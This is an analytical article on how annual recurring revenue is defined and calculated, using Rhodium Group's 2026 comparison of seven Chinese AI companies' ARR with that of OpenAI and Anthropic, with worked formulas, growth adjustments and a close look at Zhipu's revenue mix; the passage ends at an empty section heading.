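# Annual recurring revenue in Rhodium Group's 2026 comparison of Chinese and US AI companies

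## The comparison and the measure behind it

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) expresses a company's current sales as a yearly amount. Software firms first used it to add up their subscriptions. Companies that build large AI models now use it more loosely, multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve and giving investors the result. Such figures circulate for OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and for their main Chinese competitors, so analysts tend to use ARR to compare AI businesses in the two countries.

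In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published on 17 September 2026, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright compared the AI businesses of seven Chinese companies with OpenAI and Anthropic. The seven had a combined annual recurring revenue (ARR) of about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the two American companies' $105 billion. CNBC reported the result the same day, and other outlets picked it up from CNBC. How meaningful the ratio is depends first on what ARR measures, and then on what each total includes.

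### A study of financing

Rhodium Group is an American research firm that works on China and on energy and climate. A month earlier, its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) had weighed the strengths of the US and its allies in AI against China's, and argued that the West could keep its lead only by pooling allied demand and production. Tian and Wright asked a narrower question about where China's AI firms get the money to expand and how long those sources can last.

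Rhodium Group expected Chinese investment in AI infrastructure to grow by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. American companies were putting about $800 billion into data centres in 2026. Revenue does not cover the spending in either country. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments, of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. At five large American technology companies, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. The American companies covered much of the shortfall by selling bonds, while the Chinese companies relied on share sales and bank loans.

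A company that spends more than it earns has to borrow or sell shares, and both lenders and shareholders will ask how much revenue its AI business brings in. Tian and Wright found Chinese revenue and profitability far behind the American level, and concluded that continued expansion "likely depends upon equity market conditions". Rhodium used the 10% ratio in that argument as evidence of how much of the cost of AI can be covered by AI sales, not as a ranking of models or a count of users.

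The revenue comparison covers a different set of companies from the rest of the study. For the financing chapters, Tian and Wright surveyed 13 firms: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, three telecom operators, four data centre operators, and the model developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Only Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are also among the seven in the revenue comparison. The $10.7 billion therefore shouldn't be set directly against the 932 billion yuan, which includes spending by Tencent and the telecom operators, whose revenue is not in the $10.7 billion. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal ifeng that lists many of Rhodium's figures, compares the two and infers that infrastructure investment is growing faster than model revenue. The gap in absolute amounts is real, but in percentage terms the article's figures suggest the opposite: investment roughly doubled in a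 year, while Zhipu's ARR grew about twentyfold between January and August.

### The companies and how they charge

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn most of their revenue from their models, but only some of the Chinese companies in the comparison do. ByteDance, a private company, owns the video app Douyin and runs the chatbot Doubao. Alibaba is an online retailer and cloud computing provider that also develops the Qwen models. Kuaishou is a short-video platform whose entry in the comparison is Kling, a video generator in which it holds a stake of about 68%.

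The remaining four are primarily model developers. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, is from Beijing, and MiniMax is from Shanghai. Osawa, a reporter at The Information, described the two as competing to become the first AI model provider listed on any stock market, and both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis of the prospectuses, describes Zhipu as seeking customers in the public sector, which prefers on-premises deployment (a model installed on the customer's own machines), and MiniMax as earning revenue from application products. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and operated mainly as a research laboratory. According to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), it is now preparing to list in Shanghai.

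Model companies charge in two main ways. With a subscription, a person or firm pays a fixed fee, usually each month, for access to a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. With an API (application programming interface), a customer's own software sends requests to the model and receives answers. API customers usually pay by the token, a small unit of text, often part of a word, that providers use to measure a model's input and output. At $2 per million tokens, a developer who uses 500 million tokens in a month owes $1,000, and one who uses none owes nothing. 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a commentary on the Rhodium study from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes subscriptions and API fees as the American laboratories' shared sources of income. It argues that Chinese companies, whose users are accustomed to free services, have each had to find income elsewhere, Alibaba from cloud services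 and ByteDance from advertising and e-commerce.

A developer can also charge nothing for the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of "open-weight" models publish those numbers. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) found that the top Chinese laboratories often release the weights of their flagship models, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep theirs private. An outside cloud company can then host a Chinese model and sell API access to it. Customers pay the host, so even heavy use of the model may add nothing to the developer's ARR.

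All of this income is eventually recorded in a company's accounts as recognised revenue, which is revenue booked for a past period under accounting rules. Companies book it as they deliver what the customer bought, so a customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year of service adds $100 to each month's revenue. Recognised revenue is slow to appear, but auditors check the annual figures and the definition is public. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026) puts Kling's recognised revenue at more than 850 million yuan from April to June 2026, over three times the figure a year earlier.

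### Two meanings of ARR

In the software industry's older usage, ARR is the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force on a given day. A firm with 100 customers, each on a contract worth $12,000 a year, has an ARR of $1.2 million, regardless of what else it sold that month. The word "recurring" is accurate here because the customers are under contract and most can be expected to renew.

The looser usage drops the contracts. It is strictly a run rate, that is, recent revenue extrapolated to a full year whether or not anyone has promised to pay it again. Suppose the same firm opens an API, and developers spend $150,000 on tokens in August. The firm's revenue for August is $100,000 from subscriptions plus $150,000 from the API:

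(100,000 + 150,000) × 12 = $3.0 million

Its ARR is still $1.2 million by the older definition. If one developer who accounted for $60,000 of the August total moves to a rival in September and nothing else changes, the looser figure falls to $2.28 million, while the older one stays at $1.2 million because no subscriber has left.

The companies' own figures follow the looser pattern. When OpenAI closed a funding round in March 2026, it disclosed monthly revenue of $2 billion. *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？*, an essay on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), converts this to an ARR of $24 billion. Kling took in just over $20 million in December 2025, and the newsletter asiabits gave its ARR as $240 million. Neither calculation separates contract revenue from the rest of the month's revenue.

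In practice people use ARR in both senses without noticing. In *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！每经独家透视可灵AI* (温 and 李, 2026), a fund founder interviewed about Kling's valuation describes ARR as yearly subscription revenue, and the article defines it in the same sentence as an annualised run rate. The two figures would be nearly equal for a company that sold only subscriptions, but they can differ widely for one that sells tokens, as the example shows.

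Press accounts that draw on CNBC use the looser meaning of ARR for the 10% comparison. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) says ARR "annualizes a company's recent monthly revenue", and a Ukrainian report, Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше*, explains it as a yearly income forecast calculated from the latest month. These are the journalists' words and not necessarily Rhodium's, but the figures in the comparison support them. For example, Zhipu's $1.6 billion is the company's August revenue multiplied by twelve, according to 钛媒体.

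"A recent month times twelve" is a fair description of the comparison as a whole, but at least one company, MiniMax, is measured over a shorter period. Its management told investors in August that ARR had passed $800 million, and later acknowledged that this was the revenue of a single week in August multiplied by 52. Zhipu also published a weekly version of its ARR. Its revenue for the last week of August times 52 came to more than $2 billion, at least a quarter higher than its monthly version at the same date.

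### Why companies and investors use it anyway

According to the essay in 钛媒体, ARR is a sound basis for valuing a company when customers keep renewing, switching suppliers costs them a lot, and serving one more customer costs the supplier almost nothing. A firm that sells accounting software to small businesses may well meet all three conditions. API sales fit all three poorly. A developer can connect to several models at once and shift work between them from one day to the next, without waiting for a contract to end, and every extra request uses computing that the provider has to pay for.

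ARR remains in use for AI companies because the alternatives are worse for the purpose. Private companies need not publish accounts, and OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all private when Rhodium compared them. Published accounts also go out of date quickly. Zhipu's revenue for 2025 was 724 million yuan, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). That is roughly $108 million at the exchange rate implied by Rhodium's figures, or about one fifteenth of the ARR that the company reported for August 2026. Investors could not value Zhipu or MiniMax on profit either, since both were losing money. Caixin found that ARR had become investors' preferred measure for Chinese model companies at a time when they were willing to pay for the chance that a few winners would emerge. It also said that valuations might shift back towards earnings once Anthropic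 has listed.

Companies also have a self-interested reason to report ARR, because they choose when to announce it and growth from the last few weeks can be reflected immediately in the price of their next funding round. Zhipu announced ARR of $1.6 billion at the end of August and about $5 billion of share and convertible bond financing in mid-September. Nothing suggests that the ARR figure was wrong, but Zhipu had two measures to choose from, and a company raising money will naturally prefer the one that shows its latest growth soonest.

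US and international accounting rules govern when a company may book revenue, but neither defines ARR. The closest thing to an official US position is general guidance on performance metrics, issued in January 2020 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market. The Commission asks a company that publishes such a metric to define it clearly, explain how it is calculated and why investors should find it useful, and disclose any significant change of method, but the company still chooses the formula. The guidance applies only to companies that file reports with the Commission, which most of those in Rhodium's comparison do not.

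Kunlun, a Chinese group that Rhodium left out, shows how broadly the label can be applied. In July 2026 it announced, in a notice carried as 每日经济新闻's *天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元* (2026), that its AI business Skywork had passed $800 million of ARR. More than $700 million of that came from a platform for short video dramas. Over 80% of the platform's new releases are AI-generated, so there is some basis for calling it an AI business, but its customers pay to watch dramas. In 新华网's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), Kunlun's chairman, Fang Han, gave earlier figures for the group's drama platforms of over $48 million in monthly takings at the end of March and over $570 million in ARR. Twelve times $48 million is $576 million, so the ARR seems to be gross monthly takings multiplied by twelve, with no adjustment for the share the company would book as revenue. Measured this way, the business is about the size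 of MiniMax.

### The figures and the division

Press accounts of the Rhodium study give the following company figures. The dates for Anthropic and MiniMax come from 钛媒体. For Moonshot and DeepSeek, the coverage gives only the March to August range that applies to the Chinese figures as a whole.

| Company | ARR, US$ billion | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | July |
| OpenAI | 40 | not specified |
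| **Two US companies** | **105** | |
| ByteDance | about 4 | July |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | August |
| Zhipu AI | 1.6 | August |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | March to August |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | August |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | March to August |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | about 0.4 (remainder) | March |
| **Seven Chinese companies** | **about 10.7** | |

The ratio of Chinese to American ARR is then 10.7 ÷ 105 = 0.102, or 10.2%. The two American companies have 9.8 times the ARR of the seven Chinese ones. The summary at the top of the 虎嗅网 commentary gives the Chinese total as less than a tenth of the American total, which is a small error.

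Subtracting the other six entries, which add up to $10.3 billion, from the total leaves $0.4 billion for Kling. Wen Yuanxu, who runs Kling's product and operations, said in the article by 新华网 that its ARR was close to $500 million in March 2026, up from $100 million a year earlier. The two figures are compatible because the other six entries are rounded. Kling's entry can also be checked against booked revenue, which is possible for few of the others. An ARR of nearly $500 million means about $41 million in revenue for March. Second-quarter revenue was 850 million yuan, or about $42 million a month, so the March level held but does not seem to have risen much.

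Zhipu's figure is less certain. The article in 凤凰网 gives $1.6 billion for August, while Finance.ua and other outlets that follow CNBC say the company told investors it was $1.8 billion. The lower figure fits better because it matches Zhipu's own monthly calculation, and because the $10.7 billion total would be too small to include Kling's reported ARR if Zhipu's were $200 million higher.

The choice hardly affects the result. Each additional billion dollars on the Chinese side raises the ratio by a little under one percentage point, so using Zhipu's $1.8 billion would make it 10.4%. Updating DeepSeek's figure would have a somewhat larger effect, since The Information reported annualised revenue of about $1 billion for the company in late September, twice the figure in the table. Both changes together bring the ratio to 10.9%, which favours the Chinese side because the American figures still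 date from the summer. Errors in the American total would matter more. Anthropic alone makes up 62% of that total, and if its ARR were $55 billion instead of $65 billion, the ratio would be 11.3%. The ratio therefore stays close to a tenth under any of these changes. It is less certain that the figures measure the same thing. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*, which reports a very similar estimate without naming Rhodium, notes that the sums for Alibaba and ByteDance include cloud computing and other related business.

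The comparison covers selected companies, not each country's whole AI industry. The American side consists of two companies. It leaves out Google, which sells its Gemini models by subscription and through an API, and the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Amazon, while the Chinese side includes two large internet groups of the same general type. Adding Google would lower the ratio, while adding Tencent or Baidu would raise it by an amount that is hard to estimate, because they report little of their AI revenue separately.

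An earlier comparison shows how such choices affect the result. In 2025 Unique Research and the consultancy Tech Buzz China ranked the top 100 AI applications by ARR. The four Chinese developers on the list had a combined $447 million as of August that year, which ForkLog's *Chinese AI Startups Trail American Rivals in Revenue* gives as 1.23% of a total of $36.4 billion. Rhodium's figure, about a year later, is 10.2%, roughly eight times as high. Some of the difference must be growth, but the methods also differed. The 2025 ranking excluded Alibaba and Tencent, and its percentage is a share of the whole list's revenue, Chinese entries included, whereas Rhodium divided by the revenue of two American companies. The highest-ranked Chinese developer in 2025, according to The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025), was Glority of Hangzhou, in twentieth place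 with an estimated $173 million. Its best-known product identifies plants from photographs. ByteDance, which leads the Chinese side of Rhodium's table, ranked below Glority.

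## What multiplying by twelve does to a fast-growing company

Multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve gives a year's revenue only if every month is the same. When sales are rising, the latest month is the largest of the past twelve, so ARR is higher than trailing revenue, the amount the company earned over those twelve months. Faster growth widens this gap, and the companies behind the 10% ratio have grown at very different speeds, so ARR raises some of their figures much more than others.

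### The formula

Call the latest month's revenue m and the monthly growth rate g. If revenue has grown by the same percentage every month, the month before brought in m/(1+g), the one before that m/(1+g)², and so on back to the earliest of the twelve, which brought in m/(1+g)¹¹. Then:

ARR = 12m

Trailing revenue = m + m/(1+g) + m/(1+g)² + … + m/(1+g)¹¹

For any nonzero growth rate, the sum simplifies to m × (1+g)/g × [1 − (1+g)⁻¹²]. Dividing ARR by trailing revenue cancels m, so the ratio depends only on the growth rate.

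| Monthly growth | Latest month compared with the same month a year earlier | Trailing revenue | ARR ÷ trailing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | the same | 12.0m | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 9.3m | 1.3 |
| 17% | 6.6 times | 5.8m | 2.1 |
| 55% | 192 times | 2.8m | 4.3 |

At 17% monthly growth, a company that earned $100 million in August earned $85 million in July and about $18 million in September of the previous year. Its ARR, which is August's revenue times twelve, is $1.2 billion, while its revenue over the past twelve months is $584 million. At 55% monthly growth, the last three months account for nearly three quarters of the year's revenue. When sales shrink, ARR is lower than trailing revenue. For a company whose sales fall 5% a month, it is about three quarters of trailing revenue.

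### Zhipu and the two American companies

Zhipu's ARR rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to iFeng. That is a 21.6-fold rise in seven months, or about 55% a month. If growth was smooth, ARR in August was about 4.3 times trailing twelve-month revenue, which puts that revenue at roughly $370 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic grew more slowly, though still very fast for companies of their size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, puts their combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. That is growth of about 17% a month over eight months, which implies trailing revenue of about $51 billion. The dates are approximate because Anthropic's figure is from the end of July. Over seven months, growth would be nearly 20% a month, and ARR would be 2.2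 times trailing revenue instead of 2.1.

Zhipu was 1.5% of the size of the two American companies combined when measured by ARR, compared with 0.7% by trailing revenue, so using ARR roughly doubles its relative size.

The effect on the seven Chinese companies as a group is harder to estimate, because ByteDance and Alibaba account for 60% of the total and there is no comparable growth rate for either. If all seven had grown as fast as Zhipu, the 10.2% ratio would fall to about 5% on trailing revenue. The ratio would instead rise to about 13% if ByteDance and Alibaba had grown by only 5% a month, MiniMax had quadrupled since January, as the iFeng figures suggest, and the remaining three had kept pace with the American companies. In that case, ARR would be adding less to the Chinese total than to the American one.

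ARR favours the Chinese side if the five companies other than Zhipu and MiniMax grew by more than about 14% a month, or almost fivefold in a year. Kling was close to that rate, with a fivefold rise in the year to March. ByteDance may well have grown faster. Cheng reports in *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR* that the video model Seedance 2.0 alone was bringing in nearly 1 billion yuan a month by July. That is about $1.8 billion a year from a recent model, more than two fifths of ByteDance's ARR. So the 10% ratio is probably somewhat higher than a ratio of past revenue would be, but Alibaba's growth could change that.

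### A check against reported revenue

Zhipu, MiniMax and Anthropic have published accounts for 2026, against which one can test these estimates.

Zhipu's total revenue for the first half of the year was 954 million yuan ($142 million), according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. Steady growth of 55% a month from the January level gives $145 million for the same six months. 龙 reports in *智谱电话会：ARR年底指引24亿美元* that Xiao Lei, Zhipu's board secretary, told analysts on 31 August that ARR was $250 million at the end of March and $530–540 million at the end of June. Steady growth would have put it at about $180 million and $660 million. Xiao said growth came in pulses, mainly because computing capacity arrived in stages. Revenue was above the steady-growth estimate in the spring and below it in early summer, and the two errors largely cancel out, which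 makes the method look more accurate than it is.

The formula works less well for the months before January. It would put Zhipu's revenue for the last four months of 2025 at less than $10 million, but the company's actual revenue for the second half of the year was about 530 million yuan ($79 million). The 399.7% rise in first-half revenue in Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) implies 191 million yuan for the first half of 2025, and subtracting that from full-year revenue of 724 million yuan gives the second-half figure. Zhipu was then still earning much of its money from installation projects. The business that has since grown so fast was tiny, with ARR from developer tools and models of just over $14 million in early December, according to co-founder Zhang Peng in Bloomberg Law's *Zhipu Grows Revenue and Users on Path to China’s First AI IPO*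 (2025).

A better estimate of Zhipu's trailing revenue combines reported revenue through June with July and August revenue estimated from ARR. The total is about $410 million for the twelve months to August, and ARR is 3.9 times that amount. The true multiple may be a little higher, because Xiao said that Zhipu's ARR counts orders by management's own measure and that the company books some of those orders as revenue only later.

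MiniMax's ARR is harder to reconcile with its revenue, which Mo and Baptista of Reuters reported as $116.6 million in the first half, up 283%. If its ARR had risen smoothly to $800 million in August from a fifth or a quarter of that at the start of the year, first-half revenue would have been at least $150 million. Either most of the growth came after June, or revenue was unusually high in the single August week that MiniMax multiplied by 52. The second-half accounts should show which explanation is right.

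Anthropic provides the fullest test. In October 2026 it published an S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares in the United States. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the total for January to June. An amended version of the S-1 added the third quarter, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the exact revenue for that quarter, $16.956 billion. Multiplied by four, that is $67.8 billion a year, between the run rates of $65 billion at the end of July and about $71 billion at the end of September. The $65 billion in the comparison therefore agrees well with Anthropic's accounts.

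Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion. The last quarter of 2025 must have added between $1.4 billion, the previous quarter's revenue, and $2.25 billion, one-fourth of the year-end run rate. Trailing twelve-month revenue at the end of September was therefore about $35 billion, and the run rate was twice that. Two months earlier, trailing revenue was about $24 billion and the run rate was 2.7 times as high. The ratio of run rate to trailing revenue fell because growth slowed over the summer while the big spring months stayed in the trailing total. Xiao put Anthropic's ARR at two to four times its recognised revenue, depending on the date.

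OpenAI has no comparable accounts, but You and Bye give its run rate as $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion in August 2026. That growth, about 10% a month, implies trailing revenue of roughly $25 billion. Adding Anthropic's $24 billion gives $49 billion for the pair, close to the $51 billion from the formula.

### Figures from different months

The Chinese figures date from March to August. At 17% growth a month, revenue more than doubles in five months, so a March figure is less than half of a company's August revenue if the company has kept pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

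Only Kling's figure certainly dates from March, but Moonshot's and DeepSeek's could be as old. Together the three make up $1.9 billion of the $10.7 billion Chinese total. If all three figures were from March, and all three companies had since grown by 17% a month, the Chinese total would be about $13 billion and the ratio a little over 12%. Updating old figures could not raise the Chinese total much further, and Kling's booked revenue for the second quarter suggests that updating its figure would add little.

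Some dates favour the Chinese side. Zhipu's ARR of $1.6 billion is from the end of August, a month later than Anthropic's $65 billion. Zhipu's ARR in July was $1 billion, and using that figure lowers the ratio from 10.2% to 9.6%.

The gap between the two countries can also be measured in time. On the Epoch AI figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026. If growth was smooth in between, they passed $10.7 billion around the end of April 2025, which puts the seven Chinese companies about sixteen months behind. Xiao similarly matched Zhipu's August ARR to Anthropic's level in March 2025, a lag of 17 months. By the same measure, Zhipu had started out 24 months behind. At these growth rates, a tenfold difference in revenue is a lag of less than a year and a half. The Chinese companies may not follow the same path,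 since OpenAI and Anthropic had far more computing power and capital.

### ARR as a forecast

Using ARR as a forecast means assuming that monthly revenue will stay the same for the next twelve months. Such forecasts have recently been far too low. Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and earned $16.3 billion in the following six months. If a company kept growing at 17% a month for another year, its revenue over that year would be 3.2 times its ARR at the start.

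Few companies can keep that up, and there are already signs of slowing. You and Bye note that the two American companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, from $30 billion to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again, though they add that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take these rates literally. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In its filing, the company warns that run-rate growth will slow further, possibly sharply.

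Price cuts reduce ARR almost immediately. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Without these reductions, the same usage would have produced quarterly growth of about 52%. Growth in usage hid the loss, but a run rate calculated before a price cut includes income the company has already decided to give up.

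According to 龙, Zhipu's average API price has so far roughly doubled from the start of the year, while its token use has grown more than fortyfold. Its August ARR is therefore a month of sales at the higher price, multiplied by twelve. Mo and Baptista, by contrast, describe Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot as cutting their prices. If Zhipu had to follow, the same usage would bring in less revenue.

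Customers can also leave or use less. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year at the end of the third quarter, up from over 950 a year before. Ehsan sees the wider customer base as a sign that revenue can hold up, but notes that usage-based revenue can fall as fast as it rose.

The month being multiplied may also have been unusual. Zhipu had restricted sales of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, for half a year because it lacked computing power, at times letting in only 500 buyers a day. It fully reopened sales between late July and early August, and sales rose more than fifteenfold, according to 李 (2026) in *智谱分析师交流会：年末ARR指引上调25%至30亿美元*. Some of August's orders must have come from people who had been waiting for months. Multiplying that month by twelve treats a one-time release of demand as if it would repeat every month. Zhipu's ARR kept rising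 in September, which partly eases this concern, but new subscribers still have to renew.

The same doubt applies to Zhipu's newer workplace business, CoWork, which is at an earlier stage. The company reported more than 1 billion yuan of orders within a month of releasing its GLM-5.3 model. 吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*, notes that these orders are not yet revenue, and that only booked sales, renewals and usage will show whether the business lasts.

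### Run rates since September

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to the second amendment to its S-1. Ehsan calculates that this was about 14% more than a month earlier. Growth averaged only about 4.5% a month from the end of July to the end of September, so a single month can mislead about the trend as well as the level. Anthropic cautions that holiday usage can move the figure and that it may include payments from customers later found to have broken the company's rules.

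Zhipu told analysts on 16 September that its ARR had reached $1.8 billion in the first half of that month, which probably explains the higher of the two figures in the press. At the same meeting, it raised its target for the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. In *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*, Li (2026) attributes the change to new financing that eased the shortage of computing power. Zhipu also expects new income from October, when it begins to book its share of what cloud companies earn by hosting its models.

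To meet the new target, Zhipu must grow by about 17% a month from the end of August. OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at that rate earlier in the year, and Zhipu had been growing more than three times as fast through August. Like the ARR figures, the target refers to annualised orders, so Zhipu's booked revenue for 2026 will be far below $3 billion even if it meets the target.

These figures can't be used to calculate a new ratio for all nine companies. Anthropic's is from October, Zhipu's from September and OpenAI's still from August, and most of the Chinese figures are older. Updating Anthropic alone would lower the ratio to 8.8%, and adding Zhipu's $1.8 billion and the $1 billion reported for DeepSeek in September would bring it back to 9.4%. Either result shows little about how Chinese and US revenue has changed since the summer, because the dates differ even more than before.

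The dates can be matched fairly closely only for Zhipu and Anthropic. Anthropic's mid-September figure below is interpolated between July and September, and its March figure is based on You and Bye's finding that its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter.

| Date (2026) | Zhipu, US$ billion | Anthropic, US$ billion | Zhipu as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.074 | 9 (end of 2025) | 0.8% |
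| End of March | 0.25 | over 27 | under 1% |
| July | 1.0 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Mid-September | 1.8 | about 69 | 2.6% |

Nearly all of Zhipu's gain came after March, much of it in the weeks when Zhipu had new computing power and Anthropic was growing slowly. An ARR of $3 billion at the end of December would be 3.7% of Anthropic's October run rate, and a smaller share of its December run rate if Anthropic is still growing.

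## One-off contracts and custom installations

A single large contract can distort ARR even at a company that isn't growing. Suppose a firm earns $3 million a month from subscriptions. In June it also installs a model on a customer's own machines for a one-time fee of $12 million, and books the whole fee that month.

| Measure | Without the installation | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June revenue × 12 | $36 million | $180 million | $144 million |
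| ARR from contracts in force | $36 million | $36 million | none |
| Revenue in the year's accounts | $36 million | $48 million | $12 million |

In July the first measure drops back to $36 million, although no subscriber has left. The size of the jump depends on when the firm books the fee. Some contracts allow a supplier to book revenue as the work progresses. If the fee were spread evenly over six months, it would add $2 million to each month's revenue and $24 million to ARR during that period. If the customer also pays for maintenance every year, that income recurs and belongs in ARR under either definition.

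Leaving out project work causes the opposite error. If the firm keeps finding new projects and completes one such installation every quarter, its accounts show $84 million in revenue for the year, but an ARR that covers only subscriptions stays at $36 million. A fairer yearly figure would be twelve times monthly subscription revenue plus the past year's actual project revenue.

### Zhipu's installation business

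Until recently Zhipu earned most of its money from projects of this kind. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company describes its early business as "one-time licensing, project-based delivery". Its models could not yet complete a whole task on their own, so customers bought them as tools and needed help adapting them, connecting them to existing systems and running them in the customer's own environment. Many customers also wanted to keep their data in-house for security or legal reasons. A project therefore combines a software licence with considerable engineering work, followed by maintenance.

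The buyers were government bodies, state-owned enterprises and banks, according to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's summary of a study by Epoch AI. In 2025, for example, Zhipu worked with Hangzhou's city investment group on separate models for public transport, flood control, and the maintenance of roads and bridges.

The accounts divide revenue into on-premises work and the cloud platform, which consists of API sales and the Coding Plan subscription.

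| Zhipu | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises revenue, million yuan | 162 | 534 | 129 |
| Platform revenue, million yuan | 29 | 190 | 825 |
| On-premises share of revenue | 84.8% | 73.7% | 13.5% |
| On-premises gross margin | 59.1% | 48.8% | 37.9% |
| Platform gross margin | −0.4% | 18.9% | 24.6% |

The on-premises share of revenue fell from 73.7% to 13.5%, mostly because platform revenue grew so much. On-premises revenue was 20.5% lower than in the first half of 2025, but even if it had stayed level, its share would have dropped to 16.4%. The decline is steeper compared with the second half of 2025, when on-premises work brought in about 372 million yuan, more than twice as much as in the previous half-year. Project income can evidently vary a lot from one half-year to the next, and monthly income would vary more.

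Zhipu says that it deliberately scaled back its on-premises licensing and became more selective about industries, while some customers chose to move to the API. It also says that delivery and maintenance costs are partly rigid, which limits economies of scale. Each new installation needs its own engineers and upkeep, whereas API customers share the same machines and software. Zhipu gives the rigid costs only as a reason for its falling margin. 张 also treats them as the reason for the retreat from on-premises licensing, which is plausible. The margin had already fallen from 66.0% to 48.8% in 2025. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes that fall to the extra staff and resources that customers' projects required.

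On-premises work was still more profitable per yuan of sales than Zhipu's platform business in the first half of 2026. Zhipu gave up some of that margin for the platform business, which it could expand much faster and whose margin was rising.

Part of the project business is also growing. Revenue from "enterprise-level agents", systems that carry out tasks inside a company's workflow, quadrupled to 56 million yuan, while sales of general-purpose models for installation fell by more than half to 67 million. The agents need so much development for each customer that their gross margin fell from 64.6% to 35.6%. Zhipu expects large companies and public institutions to keep asking for installations, but it expects this work to be a supplement to its main income.

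### What Zhipu's ARR covers

Zhipu's published ARR very probably includes only revenue from its cloud platform. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), a commentary on Rhodium's tables, labels both the January figure of $74 million and the August figure of $1.6 billion "MaaS ARR". MaaS, or model-as-a-service, means selling access to hosted models through a cloud platform. China AI Map, a private data site and a weaker source, also describes the $250 million that Zhipu reported for March as API revenue only.

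Zhipu's accounts support the reading that its ARR covers platform revenue rather than all sales. Total revenue in the second half of 2025 was about $79 million, or $159 million at a yearly rate. If ARR covered all of it, the January figure of $74 million would mean that sales had suddenly halved. Platform revenue in the same half-year was about $24 million, or $48 million at a yearly rate, and a rise to $74 million by January is consistent with a fast-growing business.

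One comparison suggests that Zhipu's ARR covers the whole company rather than only its platform. The steady-growth estimate of $145 million for the first half of 2026 is closer to the company's total of $142 million than to the platform's $123 million. But the ARR includes orders that Zhipu has not yet booked, so it should exceed the platform's booked revenue even if it covers only the platform. The evidence for a platform-only figure is still stronger.

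Excluding custom installations from ARR affects Zhipu's measured growth much more than its measured size. Platform revenue in the first half of 2026 was 28 times its level a year earlier, but total revenue was only five times as high because the installation business was already large. The twentyfold rise in ARR since January therefore reflects only the platform business, which supplied about a quarter of the previous year's revenue.

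China AI Map estimated Zhipu's company-wide ARR in March at $300–500 million, compared with the $250 million Zhipu disclosed. The upper end looks too high, because on-premises work brought in only about $19 million in the first six months of the year and about $75 million in the twelve months to June. Adding that $75 million to the August ARR gives just under $1.7 billion and raises Rhodium's 10.2% ratio by less than 0.1 percentage points.

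One-off income could return as payments for completed tasks. Zhipu expects to move from selling access to selling finished work, with its CoWork products priced that way. A customer who pays for a security check of its software may want one every week, or may not need another for a year. Zhipu cannot have counted all of its first billion yuan ($149 million) of CoWork orders as one month's sales, because twelve times that is $1.8 billion, its entire ARR in mid-September. If CoWork grows, though, investors will need to know which orders Zhipu annualises and which it counts only once.

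### Government and custom work elsewhere in China

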